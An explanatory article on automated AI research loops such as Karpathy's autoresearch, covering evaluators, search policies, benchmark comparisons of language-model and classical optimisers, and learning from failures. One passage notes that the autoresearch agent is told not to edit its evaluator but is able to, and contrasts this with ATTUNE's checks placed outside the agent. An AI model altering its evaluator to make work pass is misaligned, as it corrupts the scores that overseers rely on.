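# Automated AI research loops: how they learn from experiments and how their improvements are verified

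## What an automated research loop is

An automated research loop is a system in which an AI proposes a change to a program, a design or a training method, tests the changed version in an experiment, and uses the score to choose the next change. People decide beforehand what the AI may alter and what counts as an improvement, and the loop then runs for hours or days without them. Most loops work on software, because a computer can edit a program, run it and measure the result on its own. A few run laboratory experiments. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026), which presents a loop that speeds up scientific code for graphics processors, also describes a closely related system, SynAgent, that synthesises materials with physical equipment.

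The best-known example, and one of the simplest, is autoresearch, a small program released in March 2026 by Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later headed AI at Tesla. In autoresearch, an AI coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) works overnight to improve the code for training a second language model. Kahn (2026) stresses in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent is improving a different, much smaller and less sophisticated model, not itself.

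### One experiment, step by step

A training run turns an untrained neural network into a working language model. A program gives the network a batch of text, adjusts the network's internal numbers so that it predicts such text a little better, and repeats this many times. The outcome depends on dozens of choices, such as how many layers the network has, how much text goes into a batch and how large each adjustment is. In autoresearch, all of these choices are set in code, and the agent edits that code.

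Karpathy (2026) divides *autoresearch* into three files. `prepare.py` downloads the text, builds the tokeniser (which cuts text into the units that the network reads) and holds the scoring code. The agent must not change this file, which contains the loop's evaluator. An evaluator is whatever scores an attempt, whether code, a test, a proof checker or a judge. `train.py` contains the network, the optimiser that adjusts it and the training procedure, and the agent may rewrite any of it. `program.md` holds the agent's instructions, which a person writes in ordinary English. The training code is short, at about 630 lines, according to Karpathy's launch post, which the investor Garry Tan reproduces in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*.

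The agent begins each experiment by reading the current `train.py` and the earlier results, choosing an idea and editing the file. It saves the edited version, called the candidate, with git, a tool that can restore any earlier state of a project. It then starts a training run, which stops after five minutes regardless of the edit, and the evaluator scores the trained model. Under the keep-or-discard rule, a candidate that beats the best score so far becomes the starting point for the next edit; otherwise, the agent restores the previous version. Either way, the agent logs the version's identifier, its score, its memory use, its status (keep, discard or crash) and a short description of the edit. It repeats this about twelve times an hour, or a hundred times a night. Its instructions forbid pausing to ask whether to continue, since the person may be asleep.

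The score is bits per byte (BPB), a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. To compute it the evaluator uses validation data: text that the network never trains on and that serves to score candidates during the search. Before each unit of this text, the model assigns probabilities to what might come next. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the unit that did come next, then

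$$\text{BPB} = \frac{-\sum_i \log_2 p_i}{\text{number of bytes in the text}}$$

A model that predicted every unit correctly with certainty would score 0. Uncompressed text uses 8 bits per byte, so a score of 1 means a compression program using the model's predictions could store the text in an eighth of the space. Dividing by bytes makes scores comparable between models that split text into units of different sizes.

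The five-minute limit allows very different candidates to be compared. A larger network may learn more from each batch but gets through fewer batches in the time, and the score shows whether the result is better overall. Karpathy notes the drawback that the best version depends on the machine, so people with different hardware cannot compare results. A short limit also favours changes that help early, since an edit that would help only after hours of training looks like a failure after five minutes.

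The rule also requires the agent to judge whether a gain justifies the complexity of the code. Under the default instructions, a gain of 0.001 BPB is probably not worth twenty lines of awkward code, but it is always worth keeping if it comes from deleting code.

### What the runs found

Most experiments fail. The chart that accompanied the release, which Tan reproduces, shows that the agent ran 83 experiments and kept 15 changes. It halved the batch from 524,000 units of text to 262,000, which leaves time to adjust the network more often within the five minutes. It also added a ninth layer to the network, shortened the stretch of preceding text that some layers use, and changed the rates at which several parts of the network learn. VentureBeat reports that 126 experiments in one overnight session lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, or just under 3%.

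Karpathy ran a larger test on *nanochat*, his project for training small chat models cheaply. The autoresearch code is a stripped-down version of nanochat's. In nanochat, the number of layers determines the network's learning rates, its width and everything else about its size. A private version of autoresearch worked on a 12-layer model for about two days. It tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20, and gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now* (2026) reports that their gains added up when combined.

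Karpathy then applied the same changes to a 24-layer model, and the gain found in the first setting held in the new one, which researchers call transfer. The nanochat project tracks how long eight H100 graphics processors take to train a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on CORE. CORE is a score that combines 22 tests. The new version cut the training time by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, Karpathy's notes on the successive records, every improvement in that version came from the autonomous search.

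This is better evidence than the falling BPB. The search had judged hundreds of candidates on the same validation data, and the more candidates a search compares, the more likely it is that some winners merely happen to suit that data. The usual safeguard is to check the final result on held-out data, which the search never uses. Although Karpathy's record was not designed as a held-out test, it comes close to one because the agent had picked its changes by their validation score on the small model, not by CORE on the large one. He also trained the final version five times, so the result does not depend on a single lucky run. Its CORE averaged 0.2690, compared with 0.2571 for the previous record holder and 0.2565 for GPT-2, even though each run used about 8% less text than before.

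The record measures the 20 or so changes together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. Doubling the depth of a small model is also a modest test of whether the changes transfer to larger models. Kahn reports that Karpathy told his followers the real thing is "a lot more complex at scale", but insisted that the remaining work is "just engineering". Others reported gains of their own within days. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, let autoresearch run overnight on an internal model and announced a 19% improvement after 37 experiments, though he gave it as a headline figure in a post, without repeated runs like those behind the nanochat record.

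### Where the idea comes from

Loops of this kind are decades old. In the 1960s, Lawrence Fogel's evolutionary programming improved small machines by mutating them at random and keeping the fitter ones. Hyperparameter search later applied a similar process to machine learning. A program tries settings such as the batch size, choosing them from a grid, at random or by Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of past scores to pick the next trial. AutoML grew out of these methods and automates the design and tuning of whole models. Companies such as Google and Microsoft have used it for years. More recent systems added language models to the loop, such as Sakana AI's The AI Scientist (2024), which drafts complete research papers, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), which evolves programs.

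Some critics therefore told Karpathy that he had rediscovered a piece of AutoML. He replied, in posts that Kahn quotes, that older methods for searching over network designs were "totally useless by comparison", because a language model can write arbitrary code, learn from previous experiments and look things up on the internet. There is evidence for both views. Nearly all the changes in the chart of 83 experiments were numbers that a conventional tuner could have varied if someone had listed them in advance. In a second round on nanochat, however, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in a related speed-training project, and it came back with new components for the network as well as new settings. That round cut the record time from 1.80 hours to 1.65.

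### A common notation

Evolutionary algorithms, hyperparameter tuners and autoresearch all fit one description. Let $H_t$ be the experiment history after $t$ experiments, meaning the record of every candidate so far with its score, crash or notes. The search policy, written $\pi$, is whatever turns that history into the next candidate $c$: chance, a statistical optimiser or a language model. The evaluator then returns an observed score $y$:

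$$c_{t+1} \sim \pi(H_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = f(c_{t+1}) + \text{noise}$$

The sign $\sim$ means that the policy can be random, so the same history may lead to different candidates. The function $f$ gives the candidate's true score, which is the value the average result would approach if the experiment were repeated endlessly. A loop never has access to $f(c)$, only to $y$.

Most of the noise in a training run comes from the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of the run, such as the network's starting values. Changing the seed moves the score slightly, even when the candidate is the same. Fixing the seed does not remove all the noise, because graphics processors do not always carry out the same calculation in exactly the same way. Prime Intellect, an AI company that set a range of models to run loops on a training speed task, deliberately left this fact out of the instructions,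 but the agent discovered it in 42 of about 100 attempts. The remaining noise is much smaller than the difference between seeds, so an agent that knows this can compare two candidates on a shared seed and detect smaller gains for the same money.

With $b_t$ for the best version so far and $y(b_t)$ for the score it received when tested, the basic keep-or-discard rule for a score like BPB reads

$$b_{t+1} = \begin{cases} c_{t+1} & \text{if } y_{t+1} < y(b_t) \\ b_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

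The rule compares observed scores, so a lucky run can promote a worthless change, and every later candidate then has to beat that lucky score. For example, one autoresearch session kept a 5% warm-up (a brief period of smaller adjustments at the start of training), but the gain did not reappear when a later session tried the same change.

In Karpathy's version, the language model that acts as the search policy does not change between experiments, and the loop learns only by adding to $H$. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) also trains the policy, using the experiments' scores as rewards. Its policy receives the instructions, the current training code and a log of the last $K$ experiments. In both designs, $\pi$ includes the language model and its harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a procedure to follow. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* warns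 that an elaborate harness makes it hard to tell how much of a result is due to the model.

### What a loop carries forward

Loops differ in how much of the history $H$ the policy uses. At one extreme, a guess-and-check loop, such as random hyperparameter search, draws each candidate without using earlier results. It uses $H$ only at the end, to pick the best candidate.

A loop can instead carry forward the best version so far, $b_t$, and make each new candidate by editing it. If 20 changes each lower BPB by 0.001 and their effects add up, a guess-and-check loop that tries each change on the original program ends with an improvement of 0.001, while a loop that builds each edit on the last success ends with 0.020 from the same 20 experiments.

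Whether a loop is cumulative doesn't depend on how many experiments it runs at once. Karpathy's public version uses one graphics processor and runs one experiment at a time along a single path, and each candidate inherits all the successes before it. If seven hundred machines each tested one change to the original program, they would finish in five minutes, but none of the changes would build on another. Karpathy wants many agents to work in parallel as a next step, which would widen the search in a loop that is already cumulative.

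A loop that carries forward only the best version of the code still discards most of the evidence. In the two-day nanochat run, about 680 of 700 experiments left no trace in the code, and a policy that saw only the code could propose any of them again. Many loops therefore also carry forward lessons from failed experiments, most simply in a table. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which uses a coding agent to search for interpretable prediction models, keeps a file with each model's name, basic idea and scores, and enters the results of standard models as baselines before the search begins. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) feeds crashes and failed trials into the next proposal along with the successes.

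The log in *AutoResearch-RL* stores the edit and a written comment beside each score, because the policy can learn little from a score alone. If a ten-layer model scores worse, the policy would learn from the score to avoid ten layers. With a comment that the model was too slow to train on enough text in five minutes, it could learn to try ten layers again once another change has made training faster.

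A loop can also carry lessons from one session to the next. The overnight run that ended at 0.9697 BPB began by applying changes that an earlier session, described in *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, had reported as successful. Both started at 0.9979, and the earlier session stopped at 0.9773. Reusing its changes let the overnight run spend most of the night trying new ones. *ATTUNE* (2026), a system that speeds up the training of large language models, has a built-in way to carry lessons over. Its agent consults a ledger of the current campaign's runs, and a separate store of lessons passes to later campaigns.

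### Four kinds of evaluator

Everything a loop learns comes through its evaluator, and some evaluators are much more trustworthy than others. The most reliable is a proof checker, a program such as Lean that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of a formal language. If the checker accepts a proof, the theorem holds, regardless of who or what wrote the proof and how many failed attempts came before, because the check has no random error. A person still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended question.

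An executable test runs the candidate on known cases and reports whether it behaves correctly. Lütke used one when he applied a variant of autoresearch to Liquid, the software that Shopify uses to build web pages from templates. Willison (2026) describes how the agent used a script that ran Liquid's test suite and then measured Liquid's speed. The resulting 93 code changes made Liquid 53% faster at its main job, with 61% fewer memory allocations. Tests like these protect only the behaviour they cover, so a candidate that breaks an untested feature will pass.

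BPB, CORE and running speed measure something real, but they are noisy, so a single reading can mislead. Before adding the autoresearch changes, Karpathy trained the record-holding nanochat model seven times with the same command. The CORE scores in nanochat's *Leaderboard* ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677, and three of the seven were below GPT-2's. That range is wider than the gain in average CORE that the autonomous search later produced, so comparing one run of each version could easily have ranked them in the wrong order. Repeating the runs reduces this kind of error but takes more computing time.

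Nobody can write a test or a measurement for some questions, such as whether a research idea is interesting or an explanation is clear, so a person or a language model has to read the candidate and judge it. Repetition helps less here, because averaging over several judges reduces their random disagreements but not a bias they share, such as a preference for confident prose. Judgement can also matter when there is a numerical score. For example, a change that beats the nanochat record still needs approval from the maintainers, who weigh the time it saves against ugly, bloated or overly esoteric code.

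How much a score can be trusted also depends on whether the agent can alter the evaluator. In autoresearch, the agent is instructed not to edit `prepare.py` but is still able to. *ATTUNE* places fixed checks outside the agent. The agent can propose a winner, but the checks determine which measurements count and which candidate is leading. They also reject any setting that would change the training objective.

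## How the next experiment is chosen

If each run takes five minutes, one graphics processor can test fewer than 300 candidates a day, so choosing them well saves a lot of computing. Random search ignores earlier experiments. Statistical optimisers use the settings and scores from those experiments, and a language model can also use the code, error messages and notes.

### Random search

In random search, a person lists the settings that the loop may vary, with a range for each, and a program draws every candidate at random from those ranges. Suppose that any result among the best 5% of possible draws would be good enough. One draw misses that group with probability 0.95, and $n$ independent draws all miss it with probability $0.95^n$, so the chance of at least one hit is

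$$P = 1 - 0.95^n$$

This is about a half after 14 draws and about 95% after 59, which take five hours at five minutes each.

Random search also wastes fewer runs than a grid when one setting has most of the effect. A nine-run grid over two settings tries only three values of each, while nine random draws try nine values of each.

But the best 5% may not be good enough. A 95% chance of hitting the best 1% takes 299 draws, or about 25 hours. The odds are much worse when many settings have to be right at once. If a good result required each of 14 settings to fall in the better half of its range, only one draw in 16,384 would qualify.

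### Statistical optimisers

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) keeps a compact summary of the history. It draws candidates from a bell-shaped cloud of settings,

$$c \sim \mathcal{N}(m, s^2 C)$$

where $m$ is the centre of the cloud, $s$ its overall size and $C$ its shape. As scores come in, the algorithm moves the centre towards the better candidates and stretches the cloud in the directions that brought progress. If larger networks do well only with smaller learning rates, the cloud narrows into an ellipse along which the two change together. The individual experiments then drop out of the algorithm's memory, leaving only their effect on $m$, $s$ and $C$.

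TPE (tree-structured Parzen estimator) keeps every experiment but uses the scores only to sort experiments into two groups. The best experiments, perhaps the top tenth, go in a good group and the rest in a bad one. For each candidate $c$, TPE estimates how common similar settings are in the good group, $l(c)$, and in the bad group, $g(c)$. It then proposes a candidate with a high $l(c)/g(c)$. Crashed runs go in the bad group, so TPE soon becomes less likely to propose settings that crash.

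Bayesian optimisation uses the scores themselves. It fits a surrogate model, a cheap statistical model that predicts a candidate's score and how uncertain that prediction is, before anyone pays for the experiment. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar scores. Before any experiments, it expects every candidate to score $\mu_0$, give or take $\sigma_0$. Suppose that one experiment has scored $y_1$, with negligible noise, and that a new candidate is similar enough for the two scores to have correlation $\rho$. The prediction $\mu$ for the new candidate and its uncertainty $\sigma$ are then

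$$\mu = \mu_0 + \rho\,(y_1 - \mu_0), \qquad \sigma = \sigma_0\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

If the two candidates are identical, $\rho$ is 1, and the model predicts $y_1$ with no uncertainty. If they have nothing in common, $\rho$ is 0, and the experiment doesn't change the prediction for the new candidate. For example, suppose $\mu_0$ is 0.990 BPB, $\sigma_0$ is 0.010, and the one experiment scored 0.980. The prediction for a candidate with $\rho = 0.8$ is then 0.982 ± 0.006. With many experiments, the same calculation uses matrices, and the scores of experiments more similar to the candidate count for more.

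The loop still has to decide which prediction to test. The candidate with the best predicted score is the obvious choice, but a loop that always takes it keeps returning to the neighbourhood of its earlier successes. Many programs instead choose the candidate with the largest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which it would beat the best score so far, counting a failure as zero. With $y^*$ for the best score so far, and lower scores being better,

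$$\text{EI} = (y^* - \mu)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{y^* - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the bell curve at $z$. The first term rewards a good prediction and the second rewards uncertainty.

A loop has a best score of 0.980, where lower is better, and two candidates to choose between. Candidate A is a small change in a well-tested region, with a predicted score of 0.979 ± 0.001. Candidate B, from the example above, has a predicted score of 0.982 ± 0.006. A has an 84% chance of beating 0.980, and B has a 37% chance. But when B succeeds, it improves the score by 0.004 on average, compared with 0.0013 for A. The expected improvement is 0.0011 for A and 0.0015 for B, so the loop tests B, even though its predicted score is worse than the best so far. If B's uncertainty were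 0.003, its expected improvement would fall to about 0.0005 and the loop would test A.

All these methods need each candidate described by a fixed list of settings. They can find the best number of layers between 4 and 24, but they can't generate a new kind of layer.

### A language model as the policy

A language model doesn't need the list, since it can rewrite the code. It has also read a great deal about training neural networks, which informs its first proposals. When an experiment crashes, a language model can read the error message and fix the fault, whereas a statistical optimiser gets only a bad score. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) describes a 27-day campaign in which a language model repaired 52 of 64 failed experiments on the first try.

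A language model lacks calibrated uncertainty. If a surrogate is calibrated, about two-thirds of the scores it predicts as "0.982 ± 0.006" will fall within 0.006 of 0.982. A language model can also write down a margin, but nothing ties that margin to the results of the current search. The model also has to follow the search by reading text. After 200 experiments, the prompt may hold 200 rows of settings and scores, and the model has to work out again which regions are promising and which cause runs to crash. CMA-ES and TPE update an explicit record of this after every run.

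### Nine policies on autoresearch

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, March 2026) measured the net effect of these strengths and weaknesses on Karpathy's task. A script collected the 14 settings that `train.py` defines with names in capital letters, including the number of layers, the batch sizes and several learning rates. The researchers set the range for each by hand. Each policy had 24 hours of training time on one graphics processor and ran three times with different seeds, always starting from Karpathy's default settings, which score about 0.991.

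Four of the nine policies were classical: random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC. SMAC is a form of Bayesian optimisation whose surrogate averages many decision trees. Another four relied on a language model. Two of these were versions of LLAMBO, which follows the Bayesian optimisation procedure but has the language model predict the scores. The other two imitated Karpathy's agent, one choosing values for the 14 settings and the other rewriting the whole training file. The ninth policy was Centaur, the researchers' own hybrid. The language model in the main comparison was Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model.

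| Policy | What it may change | Best BPB, mean ± standard deviation | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 14 settings | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| SMAC | 14 settings | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Karpathy-style agent | all the training code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, as first published | 14 settings | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
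| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version | 14 settings | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Karpathy-style agent | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

On the fixed list, TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES all beat the three policies that let the language model choose the settings, and two of those three policies did worse than random search. Random search made about 570 draws per run, because draws that crash end quickly and leave time for more. That gave it a better than 99% chance of hitting the best 1% of the space, but it still finished 0.0105 behind TPE, so the good settings evidently fill much less than 1% of the space.

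The memory column shows that the language model kept poor track of which settings ran out of memory. The published version of LLAMBO was given every crash as data and still ran out of memory in 48% of its runs, not much better than choosing settings at random. The Optuna version is weaker evidence, because it withholds crashed runs from the component that predicts scores. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that avoiding crashes matters more than trying diverse settings, but the table only partly supports this. The agent confined to 14 settings almost never crashed but came last, because its average step from one candidate to the next was only about a seventh of TPE's. SMAC came third even though more than a third of its runs crashed.

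The language model did better when it could rewrite the code. With Qwen3.5-27B, the agent took about four times as long as the classical methods to find an equally good result. With Claude Opus 4.6, then a frontier model, it reached 0.9770 and crashed in only 5% of its runs. The researchers count this as falling short of the 0.9768 reached by TPE, a 2011 algorithm that adjusted 14 numbers. But scores vary between seeds by ten times that difference, so on this evidence the two methods performed equally well. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did worse, at 0.9826.

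The 24 hours exclude the time that the language models spent thinking, which favors them. But the models were at a disadvantage because they had no tools. Each had to answer from a prompt and could not run an analysis of past results or look anything up.

### Centaur

Centaur uses CMA-ES for the statistical tracking and the language model in about 30% of the trials. In those trials, the model receives the candidate proposed by CMA-ES, the centre, size and shape of CMA-ES's sampling distribution, the five best results and the last 20 trials. The model may replace the proposed candidate, and Qwen3.5-27B did so every time. CMA-ES learns from the result of every trial, including those where the model chose the candidate.

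The language model contributes knowledge of hardware and memory that CMA-ES lacks at the start, because CMA-ES works only with numbers. In one case, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143 and an attention pattern in which every layer attends to all the preceding text. The language model changed the batch sizes to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware, and chose short-range attention in every layer, which takes less memory. It also raised one learning rate. The revised configuration achieved the best score of that run so far.

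Over that whole run, however, the language model produced 6 of the 24 new best scores in 88 turns, and CMA-ES produced the other 18 in 187 turns, so the model's success rate per turn was slightly lower. The evidence for the hybrid is its final scores, but its lead is small with the small models. With Qwen3.5-27B, Centaur's lead over TPE is 0.0005, well within the variation between seeds. With Opus 4.6, it reached 0.9739 ± 0.0012, a lead of 0.0029 that is less likely to be due to chance, although there were only three seeds.

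The language model's share of turns matters more than its size. In Centaur, Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters did about as well as the 27-billion-parameter version. But when the larger model took 80% of the turns, the score worsened to 0.9902, far behind CMA-ES alone.

### Tuning or research?

Fixing a list of 14 settings turns the task into tuning, which is what TPE and CMA-ES were designed for. Li argues that language models do something more valuable by finding better architectures. Two agents, Claude Opus (the paper gives no version) and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam video. Each candidate combined a backbone (a pretrained network that turns video frames into features), an encoder that relates the frames over time, and a set of training choices. The discrete choices alone gave 108,000 combinations.

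Li grouped the experiments by backbone and encoder and found that 94% of the variation in scores was between groups, which left 6% for everything tuned within an architecture. But the groups were very unequal in size, and with ten experiments from each, the between-group share fell to 50%.

Even the lower figure shows that architecture mattered a great deal on this task, but it doesn't show that the agents were good at choosing one. The figure describes the task, so any policy that tried the same architectures would have produced a similar one. Li's own check on a second collision dataset shows this, because architecture explained 75% of the variation in 31 experiments that a program had drawn at random.

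Comparing the agents with random search is a more direct test of their skill. After 50 experiments, the agents' best average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks collisions above other clips, where 1 is perfect) was 0.985, against 0.965 for random search. But Li started counting the agents' experiments only after the last of four software bugs was fixed. By then the agents had seen the results of more than 7,000 earlier experiments and had settled on V-JEPA 2, the backbone behind all of the top 100 results, while random search started with no earlier results. The comparison with TPE is also uneven, because TPE could only pick from candidates that the agents had generated.

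The absolute scores also deserve caution. One of the bugs caused 8,730 experiments to be scored on contaminated test data, and the paper gives 0.9245 as the best score of the whole campaign, which can't be the same measurement as the 0.985 in the comparison. The best sign of real invention is that the agents proposed feeding the features of three backbones into one model, which was not in the original design space. The best version ranked tenth overall.

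More recent evidence favours language models when the task is broader than tuning. In *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), TPE did substantially worse than every system built on Opus 5 across nine research objectives.

### The value of a good starting point

A language model can also look better than it is because of where the search begins. Systems that use one as an adviser often test a sensible default first, and the model then gets credit for the quick start the default provided. Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues separated the default's effect from the model's in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (June 2026). They tuned standard classifiers on eight tabular datasets, with five seeds each, using Claude Haiku, a small model, as the adviser.

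The adviser's first evaluation was the default, a fixed random forest, scored before any call to the language model. It reached 88.7% accuracy in cross-validation (scoring on parts of the training data set aside in turn), against 83.7% for random search and 86.7% for TPE after one evaluation. The language model's proposals added 0.40 percentage points over the rest of the 12-evaluation budget. On held-out data they did not improve on the default, scoring 0.01 points lower.

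The researchers then gave random search the same default. The adviser led by 0.20 points after two evaluations, had lost its lead by the fifth and was 0.37 points behind by the twelfth. On most of the datasets there was little room for improvement, since every method ended within about a point of the default. The exception was the vehicle dataset, where random search reached 82.4% on held-out data. The adviser stayed at 73.3% there because it kept proposing reasonable settings close to the ones it already had.

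That failure depended on the model. When the researchers repeated the test with seven models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max reached 82.0% on vehicle, matching the classical methods. The other five (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-chat, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) stayed between 73% and 75%. The finding about the default holds for all seven, but the advice to leave language models out of such searches applies best to the weaker models. It also doesn't affect the results on autoresearch, where Ferreira and colleagues gave every policy the same starting point.

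With very few tries, newer models can beat the classical methods from the same starting point. In *AgentHPOBench*, Huai, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran the baselines of 30 recent machine-learning projects and allowed five further experiments on each. On a scale where 0 matches the baseline and 1 matches the published result, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.407 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.305, while random search scored −0.034 and TPE −0.113. However, the design puts the classical methods at a disadvantage because it scores the fifth experiment rather than the best of the five, which penalises a policy that is still exploring. Five tries are also too few for TPE to learn much. In Optuna, the most common software for TPE, the first ten trials are random by default.

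### Agents that can calculate

The most recent comparison, *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, October 2026), removes one of the handicaps in the autoresearch study. It let a language model write and run code before choosing each candidate, so that it could fit its own statistical model to the earlier results. The paper tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding agents, in five fields: artificial mathematical functions, hyperparameter tuning, database tuning, chip layout and molecule design. The agent beat the best numerical optimiser in four of them. In hyperparameter tuning it scored 0.554, against 0.432 for Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process. It lost in database tuning, where it scored 0.525 against the best optimiser's 0.660.

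The artificial functions show most clearly what the code adds, because their variables have no meaning that a model could recognise from its training data. When the same language model had to name the next candidate directly from the prompt, it scored 0.460, below several numerical optimisers. With code it scored 0.661, above all of them. A language model that can run calculations therefore does not have to track the search unaided, which was its main weakness in the March study.

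Adding a ready-made optimiser to the agent's tools made little difference on average. Across eight tasks, access to suggestions from a Gaussian process changed the agent's average score from 0.589 to 0.574. The effect varied widely, from a large gain on one database task to a large loss on another.

Code only partly explains the reversal since March. In hyperparameter tuning, the model beat the Gaussian process even without code, scoring 0.519. The newer model may account for some of that, and so may the tasks, which include textbook exercises such as tuning a standard classifier on breast-cancer data. The scoring also matters, because Chen and colleagues give 70% of the weight to the best score so far, averaged over the search, which rewards a policy that starts well. They also don't count the model's own computing against its budget, so the result matters most when experiments cost far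 more than running the model. When they compared seven language models on five of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered the best combinations of score and price.

### Joining a language model to a surrogate

Centaur leaves most of the choices to the statistical optimiser. The Large Discovery Model of Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Large Discovery Models*, released in August, divides the work differently: the language model proposes and the surrogate selects. If $p(c \mid H)$ is the probability that the language model would propose candidate $c$ after seeing the history, and $a(c)$ is the value that the surrogate assigns to testing it, such as its expected improvement, then the combined policy is

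$$\pi(c) \propto p(c \mid H)\, e^{\eta\, a(c)}$$

$\eta$ sets the surrogate's weight. At $\eta = 0$, the formula reduces to an ordinary language-model loop. If the language model assigned every candidate the same probability and $\eta$ were very large, it would reduce to Bayesian optimisation.

On autoresearch, the language model first lists the quantities in `train.py` that are worth varying, and these become the coordinates of a Gaussian process. In each round, the language model proposes a pool of candidates, the Gaussian process estimates the expected improvement of each, and the loop trains only the most promising one. When progress stalls, the language model revises the list, for instance by adding a new component to the program, which gives the Gaussian process a new coordinate. This avoids the main limit of Bayesian optimisation, which is that the list of quantities is fixed, while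 keeping its estimate of uncertainty.

The researchers compared the Large Discovery Model with a plain autoresearch loop that used the same coding model, hardware and five-minute limit. Both started at 1.0069 BPB. The plain loop stalled at 0.9767 after about 255 runs. The Large Discovery Model reached 0.9342, so its total reduction was 2.4 times as large.

That ratio depends heavily on the baseline. Yu and colleagues also ran a stronger loop without a surrogate, instructing a Codex agent to stop periodically, review the whole log and plan its next phase. This loop reached 0.956 after 875 runs, a reduction of 0.051 from the same starting score, which shrinks the Large Discovery Model's advantage from 2.4-fold to about 1.4-fold. The remaining gap of 0.022 is still more than 40 times the difference the agent measured between identical runs. But the comparison uses only one search per method,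 and a second search could have taken a different path.

The largest single gain in the Large Discovery Model's run, 0.0275, came from a memory that stores short sequences of text units and takes almost no computing time. The Codex agent, which had no surrogate, came up with a similar memory, but after its last big advance it spent roughly 500 runs on small adjustments that barely changed the score. The language model could supply the idea in both cases, and the surrogate seems to have helped most in deciding which related experiments to run.

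Tests with parts of the system switched off support this division of labour. When the researchers fixed the list of quantities at the start, the search levelled off at a worse score. When they used the surrogate to choose candidates by predicted score alone, without accounting for uncertainty, the search kept pace at first but levelled off early. Having the surrogate screen 64 possible edits per round instead of 16 improved the result without extra training runs.

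A language model can also learn some of what the surrogate rates highly. The researchers collected candidates that the surrogate had rated highly in earlier searches, added short explanations of why each was worth testing, and trained Qwen3.5-9B on them. In 80 rounds of the same loop on autoresearch, the trained model reached 0.9788 and the untrained model reached 0.9825 when both wrote out their reasoning. The untrained model reached 0.9965 without written reasoning.

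## How a loop learns from failed experiments

Most experiments in a loop fail, so most of the results it can learn from are failures. A Bayesian optimiser learns from them automatically because it fits its surrogate model to every score. A language model learns from them only if the harness gives it a record of what happened, and the record is useful only if it changes what the model proposes.

### What a failure is worth

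Suppose a loop can choose from 100 ideas in ten families of ten. Every idea in one family works, and no others do. If the loop picks at random each time, each try succeeds with probability 0.1, so it needs 10 tries on average. If it remembers its failures and never repeats one, the average drops to 9.2. If it also rules out a whole family after one failure, it needs at most ten tries, and the average drops to 5.5. Avoiding repeats therefore saves 0.8 tries on average, and generalising from each failure to its family saves another 3.7.

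Generalising can also backfire. If only half the ideas in the good family work, a loop that gives up on a family after one failure will discard the good family half the time and find nothing. Waiting for two failures cuts that risk to 22% but takes more tries.

How far a failure should count against an idea depends on the test. Let $p$ be the chance, before the test, that the idea is good. Let $w$ be the test's power, meaning the probability that a good idea passes, and $\alpha$ the false-positive rate, the probability that a bad idea passes. Then

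$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{failed}) = \frac{p\,(1-w)}{p\,(1-w) + (1-p)(1-\alpha)}$$

If an idea has a 30% chance of being good and the test has a 10% false positive rate, the meaning of a failure depends on how many good ideas the test detects. If it detects 80% of them, a failure lowers the chance to 9%. If it detects only 30%, a failure lowers the chance to 25%. A loop that logs "does not work" in both cases is roughly right in the first, but in the second it discards an idea that is almost as promising as it was before the experiment.

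### Crashes, null results, harmful changes and weak tests

A crash produces no score. If the cause is a typo that would have stopped any candidate, the idea's chance of success stays at 30%, and the loop should fix the typo and run the same idea again. Other crashes are informative. Running out of memory rules out larger networks until some other change frees memory. If many different candidates crash in the same way, the fault is probably in the loop. Chandran, Kim and colleagues describe such a case at Amazon in *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026). An evaluator with a ten-minute limit timed out on eleven experiments in a row before a person stepped in.

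The harness in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* has separate labels for a syntax error, a crash in training, a model file that is too large, and a run that exceeds its time limit. After a crash, the next agent sees the last line of the error and the line of the training script that caused it. The harness hides its own bookkeeping failures from the agents, because those failures are not evidence about the idea being tested.

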